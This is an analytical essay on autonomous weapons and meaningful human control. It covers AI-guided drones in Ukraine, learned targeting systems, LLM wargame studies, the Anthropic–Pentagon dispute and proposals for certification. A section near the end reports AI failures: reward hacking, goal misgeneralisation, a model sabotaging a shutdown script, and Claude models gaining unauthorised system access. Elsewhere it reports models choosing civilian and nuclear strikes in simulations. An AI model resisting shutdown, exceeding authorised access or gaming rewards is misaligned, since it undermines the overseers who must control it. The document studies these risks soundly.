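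Most published figures for the effect on hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar. She reports that hit rates rose from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, figures on which interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed. Nobody compared matched groups of drones, and some of the companies sell the technology.

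Bondar describes the gain as three to four times, although her ranges give a factor of 3.5 to 8. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who typically succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance. If the software brings them to the same 70 to 80 per cent, their rate rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit probably comes from making an average pilot as good as an excellent one.

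Other reports leave the size of the improvement uncertain. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes and sells guidance modules, claims a rise from 20 to 80 per cent in one brigade, based on preliminary results. A front-line pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles poorly. In 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still repeated the CSIS figure. A large improvement seems likely, given how often jamming defeats an unaided pilot.

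In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of its 2025 drone purchases, though there was no public target.

A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose. If the pilot mistakes a bulldozer for a troop carrier and the drone hits it, the strike counts as a success. A high hit rate with terminal guidance is therefore good evidence that software can finish an approach, but not that it can choose a target. At the farm, the operator would still have had to doubt the label, notice the raised hands and weigh the danger to the house before she locked on. She would have lost only the chance to call off the attack during the last part of the flight. Under the US directive, such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous.

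This task is easy to widen. An expert cited in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes an operator who guides a drone to an area and leaves it to search for and identify the target. The drone may look the same, but its software now selects the target, which the pilot used to do. The expert also warns that an error during a 200-kilometre unattended flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or its own side.

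Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the drones' software could distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian. The newspaper saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because those drones spend so long over Russian cities.

### Judgement recorded before launch

A commander might keep more of her judgement in the system by writing it down. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that governs what an autonomous system may do while nobody can contact it. The directive is meant for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, missions so slow that people stop paying attention, and swarms with too many machines to watch.

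The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would simulate likely situations at a speed people can follow, slowing down a missile attack or speeding up a month at sea, and decide what the machine should do in each. The directive would then set out the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it may work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require records for a later review. The directive would therefore cover much more than the area where the machine may operate, and it would give an investigator something to check if the attack went wrong.

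Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. She acknowledges considerable evidence that these documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter, despite some successes, including with dementia patients. Patients find it hard to foresee their illness in enough detail, and the right decision changes as their condition does.

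She replies that engineers can limit a machine's behaviour in ways that nobody can limit the course of an illness, so it may be possible to plan properly for a small set of functions. The machine also can't revise what the commander authorised. That is reassuring when the plan is good, but a disadvantage when something happens that the plan didn't cover. In a hospital, relatives and doctors read the patient's directive and work out what she would have wanted in a situation she never imagined, but there is nobody over the farm to interpret the commander's plan in this way.

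Devitt's own military example supports the worry. At Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Soldiers can depart from a bad plan if their commanders let them, but the machine she describes could not depart from its authorised actions.

A directive for the farm could require the aircraft to hold fire if people beside a vehicle have raised their hands, but as with the governor, the perception layer would still have to detect the surrender. Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon that someone can justify should have a directive, but she does not claim that a directive makes every weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples are mine-rescue robots, torpedoes sent against a ship and defences against cyberattacks.

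### Widening the aircraft's task

Suppose the commander sends the aircraft against three armoured vehicles that a scout has just seen in an empty desert. It may attack armoured vehicles within a two-kilometre square for ten minutes, and she can watch it and call it back. This leaves little for an operator to judge, so the narrow-task view works well here.

Extending the time to two hours means the scout's report may be out of date. By then the vehicles may have broken down, their crews may have surrendered, or a family fleeing the fighting may have stopped beside them. Extending the area to include the farm adds civilian tracked machines and a house within range of the blast.

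Time and area also make each other worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any ten minutes there is a 2 per cent chance of a change at one farm that would have made the commander withhold her approval, and that these chances are independent. The chance that her approval is still sound after *n* periods of ten minutes, in an area with *k* such farms, is then:

> 0.98^(*n* × *k*)

With one farm, the chance of no change is 98 per cent after ten minutes and about 78 per cent after two hours. With five farms, it is about 30 per cent after two hours. Most of these changes would not lead to a wrongful attack, because the aircraft might never find a target there. The risk still rises quickly, and a better label for object 14 would not reduce most of it.

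Broadening the target type from "armoured vehicle" to "military vehicle" brings in lorries, many of which look like civilian ones. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area before diving on its target, against six Armenian military targets, which Boulanin and Verbruggen say included a bus full of volunteers. The operators reportedly kept a person in the loop. A profile for armoured vehicles would have excluded that bus, and one broad enough to include it would probably have included ordinary buses. If the target type becomes "soldier", the aircraft has to recognise every surrender.

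Finally, the commander might give up her ability to call the aircraft back. She would then have to foresee the minibus before launch, since nobody could react to it later.

The aircraft can enforce its limits on time and area with a clock and a position fix, as long as nobody is interfering with its navigation. It cannot enforce a "no civilians present" limit this way, because it does not control whether civilians are there. If a family walks into the area, either a person or the perception layer has to detect them and identify them as civilians, which is the judgement the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

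A person also has to set the limits, and needs good information to set tight ones. To be confident that a ten-minute attack in a small area is safe, someone must have looked at the area very recently. That person may well have seen the vehicles too, and could often choose the target herself. Looser limits save more work and let the weapon find more targets, but they are less reliable because the commander knows less about what the weapon will encounter. Narrow autonomy is most useful when a person can decide in advance but cannot act in time, as with a missile approaching a ship, or cannot stay connected to the weapon, as with the drones in Ukraine.

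### How far the defensive record carries over

Defenders of the view can point to long and widespread use. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air-defence systems in at least 89 countries, and the technology dates from the Second World War. They expected most governments and outside experts to see no problem with most existing systems as currently used. Anyone who says that no weapon may ever select a target by itself has to explain why a frigate's crew should let a missile hit them. This record of use is an answer to that absolute claim, although acceptance is weaker evidence than a published error rate. Larger air-defence systems have also been involved in fatal accidents, including the Patriot and Vincennes cases, which a later section covers.

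The record is much weaker evidence about the farm. A missile's course shows that it threatens the ship, whereas the aircraft searches for vehicles that may not threaten anyone. The frigate's crew know what is around their ship and are there to switch the gun off. There is no time for anyone to approve a shot at a missile, but the aircraft could often circle while an operator looked again.

One offensive precedent is the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to assess whether civilians or friendly forces in that area would be at risk. Britain, at least, has accepted an attack in which software picks the individual vehicle. Brimstone is the nearest precedent for the farm, though it cannot circle over a village for two hours.

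Weapons that can circle have had tighter restrictions. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could identify only four in service that could find and attack targets without a person, all Israeli. Users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences, where a seeker homes in on a radar's signals. Against armoured vehicles, they seemed to prefer an operator who could abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Germany, Britain and the United States had abandoned similar weapons, partly because of cost and technical trouble and partly because of the controversy about letting them choose targets.

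Practice may have loosened since then. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes drones on both sides that can increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. This shows what armies at war will use, but not how often the drones select the wrong target.

At sea, the Phalanx, a defensive weapon, can fire at fast attack boats as well as missiles. Its land version, Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. The aircraft over the farm would need a much broader target type than Centurion's, and it would operate where civilians live.

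## The view that learned systems can exercise the judgement

At the farm, the two people beside the vehicle raised their hands, and neither a rule writer nor a commander setting narrow limits for the mission could be sure they had described that moment to the software in advance. Supporters of learned systems hope to close this gap by training models on so many examples that they respond sensibly to scenes nobody anticipated.

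Parts of this view appear in US military doctrine, and Pentagon officials have argued for other parts, but no single author has set it out as fully as Arkin set out his. Even the head of Anthropic, an AI company that refuses to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence.

### Speed, rivals and the unforeseen

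The April 2026 targeting doctrine sets out the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. Under it, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon approved the doctrine without announcing it, and Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text for the report that NDTV carried. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI.

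The two reasons reinforce each other. Suppose an enemy's software needs twenty seconds to find a vehicle and fire at it, while an operator on the other side needs a minute to approve each attack. The side with the operator will lose most of those exchanges, and it can't control how fast the enemy attacks.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports a hypothetical from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in which a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that the risk of letting a machine do it would be low because the fight is in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

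Few people would object, but both cases resemble the guns that already defend ships, whose task is narrow and requires little judgement. Decisions at the farm require a great deal of judgement, and there is usually time for it.

The speed argument fits the farm example better if it is about the number of decisions. If a thousand drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, people have to make a hundred decisions a minute. Any one decision could wait, but no army has enough staff to make them all carefully.

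The argument from unforeseen situations comes closest to justifying the operator's replacement. A foundation model trained on text and pictures has processed accounts of surrender from many wars, so nobody has to list every gesture. It could also read the commander's plan in ordinary language and infer that a carrier broken down behind a barn no longer matters much, which Arkin's necessity levels could not do. If it could reliably recognise surrender and judge a target's importance, it would overcome the main objections to the governor.

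More AI might also catch mistakes that people make now. Some targeting experts hope an automatic check against public maps could flag anomalies in a planned strike, though they would have a person review what it flagged. Weeks before the doctrine was approved, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that hit an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children.

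The doctrine leaves the question open. It says that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but supplies none. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts at automation says that automation cannot replace human thinking. The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The new chapter is hard to reconcile with the rule, in the same document, that commanders remain responsible for targeting whatever tools they use, because a commander would then answer for attacks that software had started and that she might notice only afterwards.

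### A policy trained by reinforcement learning

Engineers could build a learned decision maker in two quite different ways. One is to train a policy, a program that takes in sensor data and puts out actions, by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulator and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. Training then adjusts the program so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

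> J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over many simulated flights, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The formula contains no term for law or judgement, so whatever judgement the policy acquires has to come from the rewards and the simulator. A policy would learn to spare the crew at the farm only if simulated crews sometimes surrendered and the designers had penalised killing those that did. Otherwise, raised arms would never have affected the score. The designers therefore still have to anticipate surrender, even though they no longer write a rule for it.

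Developers also have to decide how many points to deduct for a damaged house relative to the points awarded for a destroyed carrier. This is the same weighing of harm against advantage that Arkin's team put in a table. A lawyer can read the reward settings, but she can't inspect the trained policy to find the point at which it would attack even though a family would die.

The method's great strength is that a policy can discover ways of acting that no engineer would have written down. The best-known demonstration comes from air combat. In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters, to reduce the risk of its larger Air Combat Evolution programme. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) recounts how the winner, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.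 The pilot flew in a virtual-reality simulator.

The runner-up's designers described their program in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). They trained several policies, each for a different part of a fight, and another to switch between them. The program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. A program that won only 55 per cent of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty, so a single 5–0 result is limited evidence of skill, but two programs achieving it is more convincing.

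DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agents off, though DARPA said in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. The work required more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

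The agents had learned how to manoeuvre, which is mostly the job of the control layer plus some short-term planning. People fixed the rest by rule, including the opponent, the airspace and the minimum distances. A separate safety monitor, covered in a later section, enforced some of the limits. No agent had to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy, whether its pilot was surrendering, or whether anyone lived below. The flights are impressive evidence that a learned policy can fly a fighter, but they provide almost no evidence about how one would handle the situation at the farm.

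### A foundation model that reads and proposes

The other design uses a foundation model that reads reports and writes a proposal. Over the farm, it might receive the camera images, the scout's report from that morning, the commander's plan and the rules of engagement in plain language. It might then output a short recommendation that the aircraft hold fire because the crew seem to be surrendering.

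Software outside the model determines what happens to the text the model produces. The model is an adviser if the software shows that text to an officer who decides, but it starts the attack if the software turns the text directly into a command. Switching from one arrangement to the other may require changing only what the surrounding system lets the model do.

The Pentagon is already building learned systems to advise commanders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. Thunderforge uses language models to draft operations plans and wargame the options, with human oversight built in. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders and promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

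Language models have an advantage over a trained policy because their output can include reasons that an officer can read and dispute. But those reasons may not be what produced the answer, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the decision process was sound.

### What studies of language models have found

Most published tests have put models in the position of a national leader or a senior commander. These tests give some evidence on whether a model's choices are lawful and steady, but not on whether it can tell what is happening at a farm.

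An influential study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models play eight nations in a 14-day crisis. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases nuclear.

Drinkall adapted that set-up to study the choice of targets. In each of his 90 simulations, one model controlled six invented nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one such strike in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent.

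LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's average was only one or two strikes per hundred possible actions. But the models selected their targets from a menu that labelled a hospital as a hospital, so no sensor had mistaken it for a barracks. This makes the strikes more serious than their low rate suggests.

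Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty value averaged from three real attacks. The mean value of the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He stresses that these values are synthetic and useful only for comparison. All three models are now old, and a newer one might do better.

Newer models did change their behaviour depending on how the problem was framed. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

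Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. It was restrained in the open-ended games, but under a deadline it could jump from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war. Claude's win rate fell from 100 per cent without a deadline to 33 per cent with one. The samples are tiny, as Payne's totals imply that GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games and eight deadline games against the other models. Still, the result is a good reason to test a model under time pressure before trusting it with a weapon that has limited fuel and limited time.

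In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw. Some of the escalation came from the simulation itself, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. The general tendency still matters for the argument from speed, because if both sides hand decisions to models like these, each may answer the other's moves faster than anyone can calm things down.

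The largest study measured how often a model gives the same answer twice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. On questions of escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

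Some of the variation in the models' answers comes from the method. The team shuffled the order of the options and ran the models at a setting that allows randomness in the output. An engineer could reduce the randomness so that a model repeated itself more often, but repeating one of several answers it could easily have given wouldn't make that answer right. Consistency was also a poor guide to restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its escalation responses.

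There are reasons to read the results generously. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation responses, and Claude never did. Fixed menus also leave out reasonable answers. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and two officers might well disagree about the same scenario. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

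None of these models had the military training a real system would receive, and none controlled a weapon, so the studies don't prove that a learned system would fail at the farm. But supporters of this view have to show that it would succeed, and in the closest public evidence, models' decisions varied with chance, deadlines and wording.

### The reliability objection and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic made this objection to the Pentagon in a contract dispute. Its models were already in use on classified networks when the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

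Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, explained the company's position on fully autonomous weapons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, but objected that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the guardrails such weapons need do not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

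His objection that the models are "not reliable enough" would no longer apply if they improved sufficiently, so it differs from the claim that a person must always decide. He gave no error rate or standard that a model would have to meet. A supplier is well placed to know its product's weaknesses, but outsiders can't check his judgement without figures.

The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who should set the limits. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*) that the banned categories had large grey areas. The official argued that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or to have Anthropic's model, Claude, unexpectedly block some of them. Michael made the same complaint. He said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use the military would need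 over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

If Michael is right about the exceptions, the two sides were close to agreement on missile defence, which requires the least judgement from a machine. His reply is a fair argument against making a commander ask a company for permission in wartime, but it does not show that a model can tell a surrendering crew from a fighting one.

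The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, under two separate laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised military tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

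The Washington ruling raises a problem for anyone who wants a model to exercise judgement. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Whoever trains a model, whether a private supplier or the Pentagon's own engineers, shapes how it will weigh a house against a troop carrier. A commander who delegates the decision depends on training choices that she had no part in and probably can't inspect.

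### Failures shown in models and failures inferred about weapons

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) goes further than Amodei and concludes that nobody can reliably control such weapons. The white paper applies a list of failures from general AI safety research to weapons. Most of the failures are real, but the weapon scenarios are invented, and the paper reports no weapon tests.

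Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Researchers have seen it many times. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon whose designers reward it for reducing the sound of gunfire, so it attacks building sites and fireworks. Reward hacking could produce this behaviour, but the designers would have to choose a strangely bad reward and miss the result in testing. People worry more about a subtler version, in which a simulator might score a kill whenever its own software labels the wreck "armoured vehicle". A policy trained there could learn to favour whatever gets that label.

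In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right and ignored the coin. It is a small step to infer that a weapon could fail in the same way if every armoured vehicle in its training carried an active enemy crew, because nothing would have taught it to treat an abandoned or surrendered vehicle differently. Colijn and Podar's example of goal misgeneralisation, a surveillance drone that starts tracking aid convoys, could equally be an ordinary labelling error.

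Resistance to shutdown has the weakest link to weapons. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that such behaviour disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. Colijn and Podar imagine a unit under orders to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall. This could happen only if the recall passed through the learned model and the model could plan around it. A small policy that only steers and fires probably couldn't do so, but an agent built on a foundation model might, unless engineers gave the recall a route that bypasses the model.

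Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. No weapon was involved, but the incidents make the general worry harder to dismiss, because capable models acted against outsiders beyond what their operators had authorised.

Several of Colijn and Podar's scenarios also assume a weapon that keeps learning during the war. An army could prevent this by freezing the model before deployment. But a frozen model degrades, which is another failure on their list, because changes in uniforms, vehicles and tactics make its training data outdated. Retraining it between missions would help, though each new version is in effect a new decision maker.

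### A large remote model or a small one on board

The models most likely to recognise an unusual surrender are large. They run on many processors in a data centre and need far more power and cooling than a small aircraft can provide. Designers must therefore choose between a large model in a data centre, reached by radio, and a small one on board.

| At the farm | Large remote model | Small on-board model |
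|---|---|---|
| The enemy jams the link | The aircraft gets no answer and must hold fire or rely on simpler software | The model keeps working |
| The crew surrender in an unusual way | Better chance of recognising it | Less capacity for rare cases |
| The commander's plan has changed | The model can read the new plan | The model has only what staff loaded before take-off |
| The model starts making bad decisions | Staff can see this and cut it off | Nobody may know until the aircraft reconnects |

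A link good enough to send the remote model pictures of the farm is usually good enough to send them to an operator as well. The remote model therefore saves staff and time, but it does not solve the jamming problem that made armies want autonomy. The on-board model does solve it, but it is the less capable of the two, and nobody can correct it while the link is jammed. Designers can combine them, so that the small model finds and tracks vehicles and the large one approves attacks. If the link fails, that aircraft either holds fire or attacks without the large model's better judgement.

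One large supplier treats this trade-off as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published two days after Amodei's statement, lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's red lines. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone), and argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". It also relies on its own safety software, on cleared staff who stay involved, and on the contract.

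Cloud-only deployment rules out one important kind of weapon, the aircraft that must choose targets after losing its communications link. It also lets OpenAI monitor use and update its safeguards, which would be much harder with a copy inside a drone. But a model can direct a weapon from a data centre. It could study the pictures, choose a target and send that choice to an aircraft whose own software completes the approach, much as terminal guidance does in Ukraine. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter to an aircraft circling a farm. If nobody approved the choice, the whole system would select and attack a target without human intervention.

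OpenAI's other safeguards would have to prevent this, and the contract is narrower than the red line. It bars the company's technology from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later relaxation would not loosen its terms. But the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 already does not require a human in the loop.

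## The view that a human decision must remain

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, wants a treaty to set limits that Directive 3000.09 does not. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that she opposed weapons that would put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

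The ICRC's legal director, Cordula Droege, wants a treaty that sets absolute limits on autonomous weapons, above all a ban on machines that target human beings, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report. The ICRC would also prohibit weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, and would restrict other autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

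Whether a ban would cover the aircraft over the farm depends on the wording. The aircraft's target profile is "armoured vehicle", so its owners could say that it does not target people, although it would kill the crew. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has proposed a wider ban. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that it would cover weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", which might include this aircraft.

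Amoroso and Tamburrini make the most detailed case for human control in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey co-founded, and build on his work.

### Three roles for the person

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to catch failures before they lead to attacks on civilians or excessive harm. They point out that researchers have repeatedly caused deep-learning systems to make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice. The operator catches a failure when she sees that object 14 is a bulldozer. This argument fails wherever people cause more mistakes than they catch.

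They also want someone to bear responsibility. Suppose the aircraft kills the surrendering crew. A soldier who knowingly did the same would have committed a war crime, but criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander never saw the crew, the programmer never heard of the farm, and the official who approved the weapon relied on tests. Each played only a limited part in a result nobody foresaw, so perhaps no one is guilty. An operator who looked at the crew and approved the attack would not have that defence.

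A government could close part of this gap by making commanders answer for whatever their weapons do, and the state remains responsible for its forces in any case. But people can also be blamed for systems they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. An operator with two seconds to press an "approve" button would have little control over the weapon, but investigators could still blame her.

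The human's remaining role is to make the moral choice of whether a person dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a moral agent should make this choice, even if the person is an enemy soldier and the machine would have chosen the same. The crew with their hands up are appealing to whoever is watching, and the appeal cannot succeed if nobody is. This argument does not depend on flaws in the software, so better software does not answer it.

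Critics point out that a soldier under artillery fire can't appeal to the gunner either, but someone did decide to fire on his position and could have decided not to. Arkin's claim that machines could behave better than soldiers is harder to answer because, if he is right, human control would lead to more deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their case on duties, so casualty figures alone would not refute it, but they would still have to justify accepting those deaths.

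### How much control, and where

Sharkey ranks weapons on five levels by how much of the decision a person makes. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt these levels and attach a rule to each.

| Level | Who does what | At the farm | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator finds the vehicle herself | Everywhere |
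| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The software marks three vehicles and she picks one, or none | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects and a person must approve | "Attack object 14?" | Targets known and mapped beforehand, or places a person has confirmed are free of civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | The attack goes ahead unless she stops it | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
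| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone | No one is watching | Nowhere |

Levels 1 to 3 all keep a human in the loop, but Sharkey thinks the differences between them matter. He draws on psychologists' distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. When people reason automatically, they tend to accept what is in front of them and overlook what is missing. A person choosing among targets has to compare them, while a person asked to approve a target that has already been selected does not.

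Amoroso and Tamburrini would let states agree on exceptions to the top two levels, depending on what a weapon does, where and how. Circling in search of targets, learned decision making and swarming are all reasons for more human control. The aircraft over the farm circles near civilians and searches for unmapped targets, so it would need level 1 or 2.

This flexible scheme is more persuasive than a single rule for every weapon because it allows the guns that defend ships, which would be useless if a person had to approve each shot. But its exceptions mean that people supervise least where the machine acts fastest, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that an operator may not be able to follow some split-second defences at all.

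### What the design has to provide

An operator can't fill any of these roles unless the weapon's designers give her information, time and a working way to refuse.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the operator to have access to the sources behind the software's conclusion, in a form she can understand, and to an explanation of why the software proposes what it does. They acknowledge that deep neural networks mostly cannot provide such explanations, and conclude that weapons that lack them are incompatible with meaningful control. Read strictly, this conclusion rules out many weapons that use deep learning to find targets.

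A camera picture may be a simpler way to solve part of the problem. The operator at the farm doesn't need to know why the network labelled something an "armoured vehicle" if she can see that the vehicle has no gun. Radar is harder, because the raw signal means little to most people and the operator depends on software to interpret it.

The operator also needs time to look, doubt and ask for another pass. Designers can give her that time by making the aircraft circle the farm until she answers. But circling uses fuel and gives the enemy longer to shoot, and while she studies one farm she cannot study another. An army that assigns twenty aircraft to each operator has therefore cut her time per decision, whatever its policy on human judgement.

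An operator's ability to refuse an attack depends first on what happens when she does nothing. At level 3 there is no attack, while at level 4 the attack goes ahead. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adds that a human decision must change the outcome, so a system that lets software overrule the person has only the appearance of control. Refusal also depends on the army, because operators will learn to approve attacks if commanders demand an explanation for every refusal and none for any approval.

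### Certifying the design instead

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, doubts that human control over each attack is the right goal. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argues that people under pressure make too many mistakes to be a dependable safeguard. She proposes that people certify the weapon before use, based on evidence that it performs its task better than a person would. People would still make the broader, strategic decisions about what to attack.

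Certification moves the human decision to before deployment, when it can be made more carefully. An operator may have only a minute and the information on a screen, whereas a certifier can have months to review test records and hear from colleagues who disagree. Certification also records who vouched for the weapon, which helps establish responsibility.

The certifier cannot see the farm, though, and the certifier's approval, like a commander's instructions before launch, covers only what someone foresaw. The certifier also makes no choice about these particular people, so certification largely removes the human's moral role. Cummings's standard is high, and she has often warned that machine vision is brittle, so her proposal would not immediately allow the use of today's weapons that use machine learning.

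The choice between control and certification depends on how well people actually supervise weapons, and the best-documented cases come from air defence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

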